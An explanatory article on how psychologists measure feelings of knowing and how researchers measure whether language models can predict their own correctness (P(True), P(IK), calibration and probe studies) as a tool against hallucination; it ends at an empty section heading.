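# Testing Whether Language Models Know What They Know: Confidence Methods from Psychology and Their Use Against Hallucination

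## How psychologists test whether people know what they know

Metacognition is the judging and regulating of one's own knowledge and thinking. Since 1965, psychologists have run experiments on one part of it, whether people who cannot recall an answer can still tell that they know it. The experimenter asks, "Would you recognise the answer if you saw it?" and then tests whether the person was right. From 2020 on, researchers put similar questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared a model's confidence with how often its answers were correct. They did so partly because language models hallucinate, producing plausible false statements and presenting them as fact. If a model's confidence were reliably lower when it hallucinated, its developers could train it to check its answer or admit that it does not know. A model's "metacognition" here means only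 that its confidence matches its performance, whether or not it experiences anything.

A false answer given with confidence usually does more harm than "I don't know", because the listener has little reason to check it. Much the same is true of people's own memories. *Metamemory* (Koriat, 1998) describes an experiment in which Koriat and Morris Goldsmith asked students general-information questions, paid them one Israeli shekel for each right answer and charged them one for each wrong answer. Some students had to answer every question, while others could skip. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 shekels on average, so skipping, which earns nothing, is better whenever *p* is below one half. The students who could skip were more accurate and made more money. Their confidence in an answer, stated in one phase of the experiment, almost perfectly predicted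 whether they volunteered it in another, with correlations of .93 for multiple-choice questions and .97 for open ones.

On some other questions, people's confidence has little to do with whether they are right. The students relied on their confidence just as much on these questions, and would have lost a lot of money if the experimenters had collected the debts. Being free to withhold an answer helps only to the extent that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so psychologists need to measure that separately.

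### Hart's procedure

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the method that most of this research uses. A participant tries to recall the answers to a series of general-information questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" For each question they fail, the participant predicts whether they would recognise the correct answer. Psychologists call this prediction a feeling of knowing, which is a judgment that one knows an answer one has not produced. The participant then takes a multiple-choice test on the failed questions, choosing, for example, between Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter, and the experimenter checks the predictions against the results.

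Participants may fail to recall a name because they know it but cannot retrieve it at that moment, or because they have never heard it. The multiple-choice recognition test can separate these two cases.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. In both, people could predict with fair accuracy which of the answers they had failed to recall they would later recognise. Samples this small would be weak evidence on their own, but dozens of later experiments used the procedure or a variant of it, with children, older adults and geography students, and with materials from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the standard finding as accuracy that is reliably above chance but far from perfect.

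Part of the shortfall comes from the test. With four alternatives, a participant who knows nothing still picks the right one a quarter of the time. Participants can also reach the right answer by ruling out the other three, which doesn't show that the answer was in memory. And the wrong alternatives may be tempting for one question and absurd for the next. These effects add noise, so a multiple-choice test tends to understate how accurate people's judgments are.

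### Scoring the judgments

Suppose a participant has failed to recall ten answers. She predicts that she would recognise five of them and miss the other five. On the test, she recognises four of the five she expected to recognise and two of the five she expected to miss. Whether this makes her a good judge of her own memory depends on the standard used.

One desirable property of confidence is discrimination, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Psychologists usually measure it with the gamma correlation, which uses every pair of one item she recognised and one she did not, except pairs in which her two judgments were the same. In 4 × 3 = 12 of the remaining pairs, she had the higher expectation for the item she went on to recognise, and in 1 × 2 = 2 she had the higher expectation for the other item. Gamma is the difference between these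 counts divided by their sum, (12 − 2)/(12 + 2) = 0.71. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the judgments carry no information.

Machine-learning researchers prefer the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Her six recognised and four unrecognised items form 24 pairs. Twelve pairs are in the right order, two are in the wrong order, and ten are ties, which count half each, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71. Gamma is also 0.71 here, but this is a coincidence because the two measures use different scales, with guessing scoring 0 on gamma and 0.5 on AUROC. When there are no ties, gamma is twice the AUROC minus one.

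Confidence should also be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. To measure this, the participant has to state her confidence as a number. Suppose she gives each of the first five items a 90% chance of recognition and each of the other five a 50% chance, then gets four of the first five and two of the other five right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Her accuracy was 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points in each, so the error is 0.10.

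A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Her four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, her one wrong answer at 0.9 contributes 0.81, and her five answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, whether right or wrong. The total is 2.10, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.21.

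If she now lowers every rating by a tenth, or gives up distinguishing and rates all ten items 0.6, the scores change as follows.

| Ratings for the two groups | Gamma | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | undefined | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

Lowering the ratings fully corrects the calibration but doesn't change gamma or AUROC, which depend only on the order of the ratings. In the last row, every item is rated 0.6. Because six of the ten items were right, these ratings are perfectly calibrated, but they are useless for deciding which questions to skip. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ordering. If we know that a person's ratings run 0.1 too high, we can subtract 0.1 from each, but no such correction will fix ratings that are in the wrong order.

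The Brier score responds to both faults. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when one reports one's true probability. If the true chance is *p* and the report is *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *q* = *p*, so reporting a probability that is too high or too low worsens the score on average. Expected calibration error lacks this property, as the flat 0.6 shows, and it also depends on how the researcher draws the groups.

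By these measures, human feelings of knowing are modest predictors. Nelson and colleagues had 32 students answer questions until each had missed 21, then rank the missed questions by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. The average gamma between these rankings and performance on a four-option recognition test was .29, which would correspond to an AUROC of about .65 if there were no ties. To avoid the noise in multiple-choice tests, they also flashed each correct answer on a screen for about 27 milliseconds, then repeated it for about 4 milliseconds longer each time until the student could read it. Answers with a stronger feeling of knowing needed somewhat fewer exposures (gamma −.16). This relation was weak, but it could not have been produced by lucky guesses or by the wrong alternatives offered in a multiple-choice test.

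### Monitoring and control

A feeling of knowing is a prospective judgment, made before the person has any answer. A retrospective judgment rates an answer the person has already produced, as in "How sure are you that it is Jupiter?" It can draw on evidence that a prospective judgment lacks, because the person can inspect the answer and notice how easily it came. People can use a prospective judgment to decide whether a search is worth starting or continuing, and a retrospective one to decide whether to report the answer.

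The standard account of how judgment guides action comes from Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 distinguished monitoring, which is assessing one's own knowledge, from control, which is acting on that assessment, for instance by declining to answer or by searching longer. Much of the evidence for control comes from how people spend their time. Koriat reports that people who set their own pace when studying a list divide their time according to how well they think they have learned each item. People also search longer for an answer when they feel that they know it. Nelson and colleagues found that this effect was substantial when the person ended up with no answer, but vanished or reversed when the person guessed wrongly. Thinking of a wrong answer seems to end the search that a strong feeling of knowing would otherwise prolong.

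Monitoring and control can fail separately. The students in the shekel experiment had excellent control throughout, volunteering the answers they were sure of and withholding the rest, and they did badly only where their monitoring was bad. Someone can also have the opposite fault, recognizing when they don't know an answer but tending to give one anyway. Tests that let the subject decline a question, which researchers have since given to animals and language models, measure control directly.

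### What the feeling rests on

Hart proposed that people can judge whether they know an answer they cannot produce because they have a memory monitor, which detects whether the answer is stored before the search for it begins. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lets the computer check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would help a fallible memory by saving the effort of searching for things that are not there. It would also explain why the judgments are accurate, and for a long time psychologists took their accuracy as evidence that the monitor existed.

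One view is that people have privileged access to their own knowledge, meaning they have information about it that an outside observer of the same questions and answers would lack. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) tested this in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*. In their experiment, 106 people attempted questions, predicted which of the missed answers they would recognise, and then took the recognition test. The aim was to find out how much these predictions depend on information only the person has, and how much on behaviour that others could also observe.

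In rival accounts to Hart's, people infer what they know from cues. Lynne Reder and Janet Metcalfe each proposed that the main cue is the familiarity of the question. Someone who often reads about astronomy finds the words of a question about planets familiar, and so expects to know the answer. *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge* (Koriat, 1994) summarises the supporting evidence from priming experiments, in which people see certain words before the questions, sometimes in a seemingly unrelated task. Seeing words from the question beforehand raised the feeling of knowing, but seeing the answer beforehand did not. If a monitor inspected the stored answer, the results should have been the reverse. Reder also found that people can judge whether they know an answer faster than they can retrieve it, which suggests that they quickly assess the question before any real search of memory.

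Koriat proposes that the feeling of knowing comes from the search itself. When people try to recall a name, they think of fragments such as a first letter, the look of a book cover, or a related name. The more fragments they recall, and the more easily, the stronger their feeling that they know the name, even if the fragments are wrong. Koriat describes spending a day at a conference trying to remember who wrote a book on thinking. He was sure the name contained a W and an N, and less sure of an S. A friend suggested Wason, which was wrong but was evidently the source of the letters. Once Koriat put those letters aside, he remembered the name, McKellar, which contains none of them. He had been right all day that he knew the name, but if his account is right, much of his certainty came from fragments of a different one.

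He argues that the feeling is usually accurate because memory is usually accurate. What comes to mind about something one has learned is more often right than wrong, so the amount that comes to mind is a fair guide to whether one knows the answer. His account, unlike Hart's, implies that the feeling of knowing should stop predicting recognition on questions where most of what comes to mind is wrong. In extreme cases, a stronger feeling should go with worse recognition.

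### Questions chosen to mislead

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this with 36 psychology students and 95 questions, a large share of which he had chosen because they tend to draw wrong answers. The students wrote down an answer if they had one, estimated the chance, from 25% (a blind guess) to 100%, that they would pick the right answer out of four, and then took the four-choice test. Unlike Hart, he asked for this estimate on every question, including those the student had answered. Two years earlier, he had objected to the usual practice of asking only when recall fails. If a person asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain says Andorra, the experimenter moves on. If the person says Liechtenstein, the experimenter treats this as a failure of recall and asks for a feeling of knowing. The two cases may feel the same to the person,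 who can also tell from the request that the answer was wrong.

For each question, he counted how many students gave any answer and what share of those answers were right. Fourteen students answered the question about the first Roman emperor, and none of them named Augustus. Only six answered the question about Bob Dylan's original family name, and all six wrote Zimmerman. Most answers were right on 52 of the questions, and most were wrong on 37.

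The more that came to mind, the higher students rated their chances of recognising the right answer. Their ratings averaged 95% after they had given a right answer, 84% after a wrong one and 59% after none. Gamma was .69 on the ordinary questions but −.05 on the misleading ones, which is no better than chance. Over all the questions together it was .49, which made the students look like decent judges of their memories. When students felt surest about a misleading question, they put their chances at 94% on average but recognised the right answer only 30.5% of the time. The same wrong answers were used to sort the questions and to score the judgments, which could have made the result circular, so Koriat repeated the analysis on only those occasions when a student had given no answer. Gamma was then .50 on the ordinary questions and −.05 on the misleading ones.

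Students' feeling of knowing had not predicted whether they would recognize the answers to misleading questions, but a stronger feeling had not predicted worse recognition either. Koriat suspected that students with time to think were weighing what they had retrieved, and that some of those who felt sure had good grounds, such as having lived in Canberra. So he ran a second experiment with 30 new students, giving them five seconds per question and telling them not to search for the answer. He used 37 ordinary and 37 misleading questions, matched for the number of answers they had drawn in the first experiment, and added 36 obscure ones on which few people had any idea. The recognition test now had two alternatives, so a guess had a 50% chance of being correct. The results below exclude the few questions that students answered within the five seconds.

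| Type of question | Average judgment | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | .31 |
| Misleading | 76.4% | −.18 |
| Obscure | 58.7% | .02 |

This time the reversal appeared, and 24 of the 30 students showed it. Average judgments were practically the same for the ordinary and misleading questions, although students later recognised 73.3% of the answers to the ordinary questions and 43.9% of the answers to the misleading ones. The obscure questions had a recognition rate close to that of the misleading ones (45.1%) but received much lower judgments. The number of different wrong answers a misleading question had drawn in the first experiment did not affect the judgments either. Conflicting clues did not lower confidence in these quick judgments, although one would expect them to if the students were weighing them up.

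The reversal is partly due to the design. Koriat used the most frequent wrong answer from the first experiment as the wrong alternative on the test, so students whose feeling came from that answer saw it as one of the options. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often people's feelings mislead them in ordinary life, where few questions are traps, but it does help show where the feelings come from. If the feelings came from direct access to the stored answer, they should have differed between the two kinds of question. The results are also hard to explain with the simplest version of the familiarity account, because the accuracy of a five-second feeling depended on whether other people's answers to the question had been right, and the familiarity of its words gives no obvious reason for that. Still, familiarity and partial information can both contribute. A familiar question may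 prompt a search of memory, and whatever the search finds may then strengthen the feeling.

In the first experiment, judgments were about ten points higher after right answers than after wrong ones, as if the students had some sense of which was which. Koriat grants that this could reflect direct access, as Hart proposed, but prefers the explanation that right answers come to mind more easily. In a later experiment with 26 people, *The relationship between feelings-of-knowing and partial knowledge for general knowledge questions*, the feeling of knowing predicted recognition only where people had some correct partial knowledge, as Koriat would expect. But the feeling also rose with the amount of correct partial knowledge, which complicates his account. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether the correctness of partial knowledge matters at all.

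Retrospective confidence shows the same weakness. Koriat describes an earlier experiment in which English speakers guessed the meanings of words in unrelated foreign languages and rated how sure they were. More confident answers were more likely to be correct for words that most people got right, but less likely to be correct for words that most people got wrong. The choice of questions therefore matters when testing a language model, because confidence can match correctness fairly well on average if the popular answer is nearly always the true one.

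### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In an invented example where each city is one token, a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1 after the words "The capital of Australia is". The program usually picks by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce Canberra on one run and Sydney on the next.

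A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three cities get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 2, they get 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in ways that psychologists can't use with a student. They can read the model's probabilities directly, or ask it the same question a hundred times, with no record of its earlier answers, and count how often each answer comes up. They can also ask the model to write down how sure it is, as they would ask a person. All of these measures reflect more than belief. Token probabilities depend on wording, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability of a single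 answer. A long answer gets a low probability even when it is true, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

Two stages of training shape a model's probabilities. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. It is usually scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, which is a proper scoring rule. This gives some reason to hope that its probabilities are calibrated at this stage, at least about what people write. What people write may differ from what is true, as when they name Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital. The second stage, post-training, uses examples or rewards to turn the model into an assistant. Rewarding answers that people like or that pass a test changes the probabilities again, and may not keep them in line with how often the answers are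 right.

For language models, the measure most similar to Hart's judgment is P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied in 2022. It is a model's predicted chance of answering a question correctly, given before any answer. Hart asked only about questions that a person had just failed, but a model can give P(IK) for every question, and the researcher then checks it against the model's answers.

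## Anthropic's 2022 study of models judging their own answers

In July 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested four language models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Except in one quick experiment described near the end of this section, the models had been trained only to predict text, with no post-training. The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is easy to read, and worked up to testing whether a model can predict from a question alone that it will answer correctly.

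### Choosing between lettered options

A typical prompt contains a question about who the first president of the United States was, followed by the choices (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and then the word "Answer". The model's confidence in Washington is the probability it gives to (B). In this format, the larger models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models; MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects; and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions.

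Calibration depends heavily on labeling the answer options with letters. A letter is a single token, so paraphrases of an answer can't split its probability. Calibration was worse when Kadavath and colleagues used BIG-Bench's default format, in which the model must copy out the whole option. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, they saw no clear relation between accuracy and calibration, so a model could do badly on a task and still give its answers suitably low probabilities.

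A model can choose the best of several options by comparing them, without judging whether any of them is true. To admit ignorance, it must also make that judgment. The researchers tested for this judgment by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help.

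A true-or-false format worked better. Each multiple-choice question became two items, one with the correct answer and one with a randomly chosen wrong option, and the model had to say whether the proposed answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated on these items except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

### P(True): judging an answer already given

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. In psychologists' terms, it is a retrospective judgment. To obtain it, the researchers first let the model answer an open question in its own words. They then gave it a new prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options (A) True and (B) False, and read off the probability of (A). The questions came from several sources:

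- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- LAMBADA, which asks for a missing word in a passage from a story
- simple arithmetic
- GSM8K, a set of school maths problems told as short stories
- HumanEval, a set of programming exercises

Models have more trouble judging their own answers than judging options from a test. A randomly chosen wrong option, such as Michael Jackson for a question about the first president, is often easy to reject, but a model's own wrong answers are ones it already rates as plausible. The researchers confirmed this by having models of each size judge answers written by models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier for every model to sort into right and wrong. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers.

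The zero-shot prompts contained no examples from the task being tested, though some included six fixed examples that the researchers had written. With these prompts, P(True) was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated and often near 50%. With 20 examples from the same task (20-shot), calibration became reasonably good. The extra examples improved calibration more than AUROC. This would be expected if they mainly show the model how often answers to such questions are right, since that helps it set its overall level of confidence but not rank one answer above another.

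The model distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better when it could see several of its own attempts. The researchers sampled five answers, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked whether a particular one was true. In their example, the question was who the third president was, and the five answers were James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. The list shows that Monroe came up only once and that there was little agreement. The method helped substantially on tasks with short answers, but less on programming and maths problems, where each answer is long.

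Kadavath and colleagues also tried measuring disagreement among a model's answers directly, without asking the model to judge them. They sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated how widely they spread. On trivia, answers were more likely to be correct when the spread was narrow. On HumanEval, the measure became less informative as the models grew, because larger models solved more of the exercises and often wrote several different correct programs for the same one.

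P(True) can be used to decide which answers to keep. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers took this as evidence that, as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The models learned from human text, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate "the truth" from "what humans say". If most writers share a mistake, a model may repeat it and give it a high P(True), much as Koriat's students could feel sure about questions that brought a popular wrong answer to mind.

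### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

To train a model to produce P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had it write 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 30 times, 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then added an output head, a small component that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question into a number between 0 and 1.

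The training penalises the head by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each label. For the question above, the total penalty for predicting *q* is −20 ln *q* − 10 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 20/30. The head therefore does best by predicting the share of the model's answers that are right. Because this share includes lucky guesses, it can overstate what a model knows. Asked to "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100", a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, because 74 of the 100 numbers are composite.

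The researchers adjusted the whole model during this training, not just the new head. The model therefore learns P(IK) from a long record of its own successes and failures, and a good score doesn't show that the original model already had an estimate of what it knew. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) instead uses P(IK) to mean the share of 20 sampled answers that were right, measured directly without a trained predictor.

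The table gives the largest model's results after P(IK) training on TriviaQA alone and after P(IK) training on TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic and a set of Python functions to complete. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
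|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The model trained only on trivia did less well on other tasks. It ranked arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer correctly better than it ranked trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse because its ratings didn't match how often it was right. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly every question a low rating, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time.

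Training on more tasks largely solved these problems for the tasks included. GSM8K is the better test of whether the skill carries over to new tasks. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, a useful gain but still well below the results on familiar tasks. The model also went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Its Brier scores on GSM8K look better than they should, because it got most of the problems wrong and could score well by giving every answer a low chance of being correct.

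P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had no supporting text. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. Relevant articles raised P(IK) across TriviaQA, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On GSM8K, showing more of a worked solution generally raised P(IK). Worked solutions that led to a wrong answer raised it less than correct ones, while solutions to a different problem lowered it.

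These results are evidence against the idea that the head had only memorised which topics the model was good at. They do not show that the model has privileged access to its own knowledge, because any competent reader can see that an article about Idaho's rodeo hall of fame will help with the question.

### How this differs from Hart's procedure

Scores from Hart's procedure can't be compared directly with scores for P(IK), because Hart asked people only about answers they had failed to recall. This removed the questions people could answer, which are the easiest to feel sure about, so people had to make finer distinctions among the rest. The model's AUROC of 0.864 covered all trivia questions, while the gamma of .29 for the students tested by Nelson and colleagues came only from questions they had missed, so these scores don't show that the model was a better judge of its knowledge than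 the students were.

P(IK) training also has no equivalent of Hart's recognition test. If a model almost never writes the right name but would pick it from four options, its P(IK) should be low, because the head learns to predict whether the model will write the right answer. Hart's participants might have had a strong feeling of knowing the same name, and the recognition test would have confirmed it.

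The model also had advantages over Hart's participants. It trained on many questions and received the results, while they had only what they had learned about their memories in ordinary life. Making 30 independent attempts at each question also gave a graded target, such as 20 out of 30, whereas a person either recognises an answer or doesn't.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

P(IK) may measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than a model's self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for every model, and a model that has learned to spot them can predict its own failures without knowing anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but were trained on different text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and model B on one pass through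 that collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own successes on TriviaQA.

The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so the researchers looked at the ones that only one model got right. The test set had 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right.

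Each model gave higher P(IK) ratings to the set of questions it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have rated the same set higher, so something about the particular model was affecting its score. The effect is small, about six percentage points, and each model's average P(IK) was below 50% for the questions it got right.

Even this difference doesn't require privileged access. If B's training data had included more about films, a head trained on B's record would learn that B does well on film questions, but anyone else who studied the record could learn the same thing. Jameson and colleagues had faced the same problem when studying people.

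In a second experiment, the researchers therefore trained each model on A's successes and failures and, separately, on B's. If a model has extra information about itself, it should learn to predict its own successes and failures better than the other model does. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Model that learns to predict | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
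| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B was better than A at predicting B, but the two were equally good at predicting A. Results were similar on the questions where the models differed. The researchers called this mixed but encouraging. B may have been the better learner, which would explain its lead on its own answers but not the tie on A's. Averaging over both targets removes any overall advantage, since each model counts once as a predictor of itself and once as a predictor of the other. On average, the models' AUROC was about 0.01 higher when predicting themselves than when predicting each other. With only one pair of models, a difference this small could easily be chance.

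### Whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model can

Later researchers have tested this with more models, and many are more sceptical. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of the reported success in predicting hallucinations comes from cues in the questions. In one set of factual questions, a model's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many domains, so a predictor could do well just by identifying the domain. The form of a question also gives clues, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

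In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated the crossed-training experiment with larger and more varied models. One pair was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama3-70B. Each learned to predict whether its own or the other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. In one condition it predicted from the question alone, like P(IK), and in the other from the question and the full answer, like P(True). The table gives the AUROCs.

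| Predictor and target | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicting Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicting Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama predicting Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicting Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it spot wrong answers from any model. When the predictors saw only the question, the two models performed more similarly, and the researchers concluded that neither had a reliable advantage in predicting itself. They found the same when they had five models judge one another without training them to do so. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and the other four models each predicted Mistral-7B's correctness better than Mistral-7B did.

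When Qwen and Llama saw only the question, their AUROC, averaged over both targets as before, was about 0.01 higher for predicting their own correctness than for predicting each other's. This is the same small advantage as in the 2022 experiment. Once they could see the answers, their AUROC was about 0.02 lower on their own than on each other's. Two smaller models from the same families showed the same pattern. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the earlier finding that models have the most trouble spotting their own mistakes. A stronger model is a better judge of whether a finished answer is right than the model that wrote it.

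Training on several models' answers can also teach a model to judge its own answers better than training on its own alone. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own graded answers and another on the graded answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B. The second copy was better at predicting whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835, though it saw about eight times as many examples.

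The best evidence for privileged access comes from Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*. They suspected that agreement between models was hiding this access. On factual questions, pairs of models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a predictor that is right about one model is usually right about the other. They gave questions to several models and recorded the hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or a different model's.

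Across all questions, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA, the probe that used the model's own states had an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative, depending on the model. The results were similar on another set of factual questions and weaker on a third. There was no advantage on maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on that model, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem, so any model's hidden states can reflect it.

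Their result is good evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to the model, but the selection of questions exaggerates how useful that information is. On questions where one model succeeds and the other fails, anything in the other model's states that reflects its own success is misleading about the first model's. The absolute scores were also low. The published figures imply that Gemma-2-9B's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 on the selected trivia questions, averaged over the stages of the model's computation, where guessing would give 0.50. The probes did better than this average at some later stages, and the largest advantage on TriviaQA at the best stage was 0.081.

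The researchers also reduced the questions to their names and nouns, and the probes kept much of their success on factual questions. This resembles the familiarity account of people's feeling of knowing.

Once a model starts working on an answer, more information specific to that model may become available. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions after accounting for question difficulty. They could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, where difficulty is the same. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a related test of 16 models that answer questions about images. As the images became less detailed, a model's loss of accuracy was weakly correlated with the probability it gave its own answers (a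 partial correlation of 0.23), but not with the probabilities other models gave theirs (−0.01).

Similar comparisons of how well models predict their own behaviour, whether or not their answers are right, also give conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on facts about another model's behaviour predicted it as well as that model predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers were more helpful for predicting its behaviour than another model's explanations of the same answers.

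When a model predicts itself best, there is more than one possible reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over earlier experiments of this kind. Critics argued that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. On this view, a model could predict its own successes well just because the same questions are easy for both the predictor and the target.

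Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access alone would not amount to introspection. A language model uses its hidden states in everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody concludes from this that it is observing itself. They argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as its own, which accurate reports alone can't establish.

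On current evidence, a model may have a little information that other models lack about which facts it knows, but most of what P(IK) predicts can be learned from the question and a record of past answers. P(IK) is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, but it can still help developers decide when a model should decline to answer.

### Calibration after training on human feedback

In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions of their models that had been further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. These versions were badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, because such training tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

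Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three different tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and 0.9 to 0.71, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. That one setting worked for all three tests suggests that the training had exaggerated the model's confidence fairly uniformly and left the underlying information largely intact. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that this adjustment can't fix.

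Xiao and colleagues tested P(True) on post-trained models and got widely varying results. They asked each model whether its answer to an MMLU question was correct and measured the probability of "yes". Qwen3-32B did well, with an AUROC of 0.861 and an expected calibration error of 0.074. Llama3-70B, a larger model, had an AUROC of only 0.584 and an error of 0.200. A higher temperature might reduce Llama3-70B's calibration error, but it wouldn't change the AUROC, because with only "yes" and "no" to choose from, temperature doesn't affect how the answers rank by P(True).

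## Asking models to state their confidence in words

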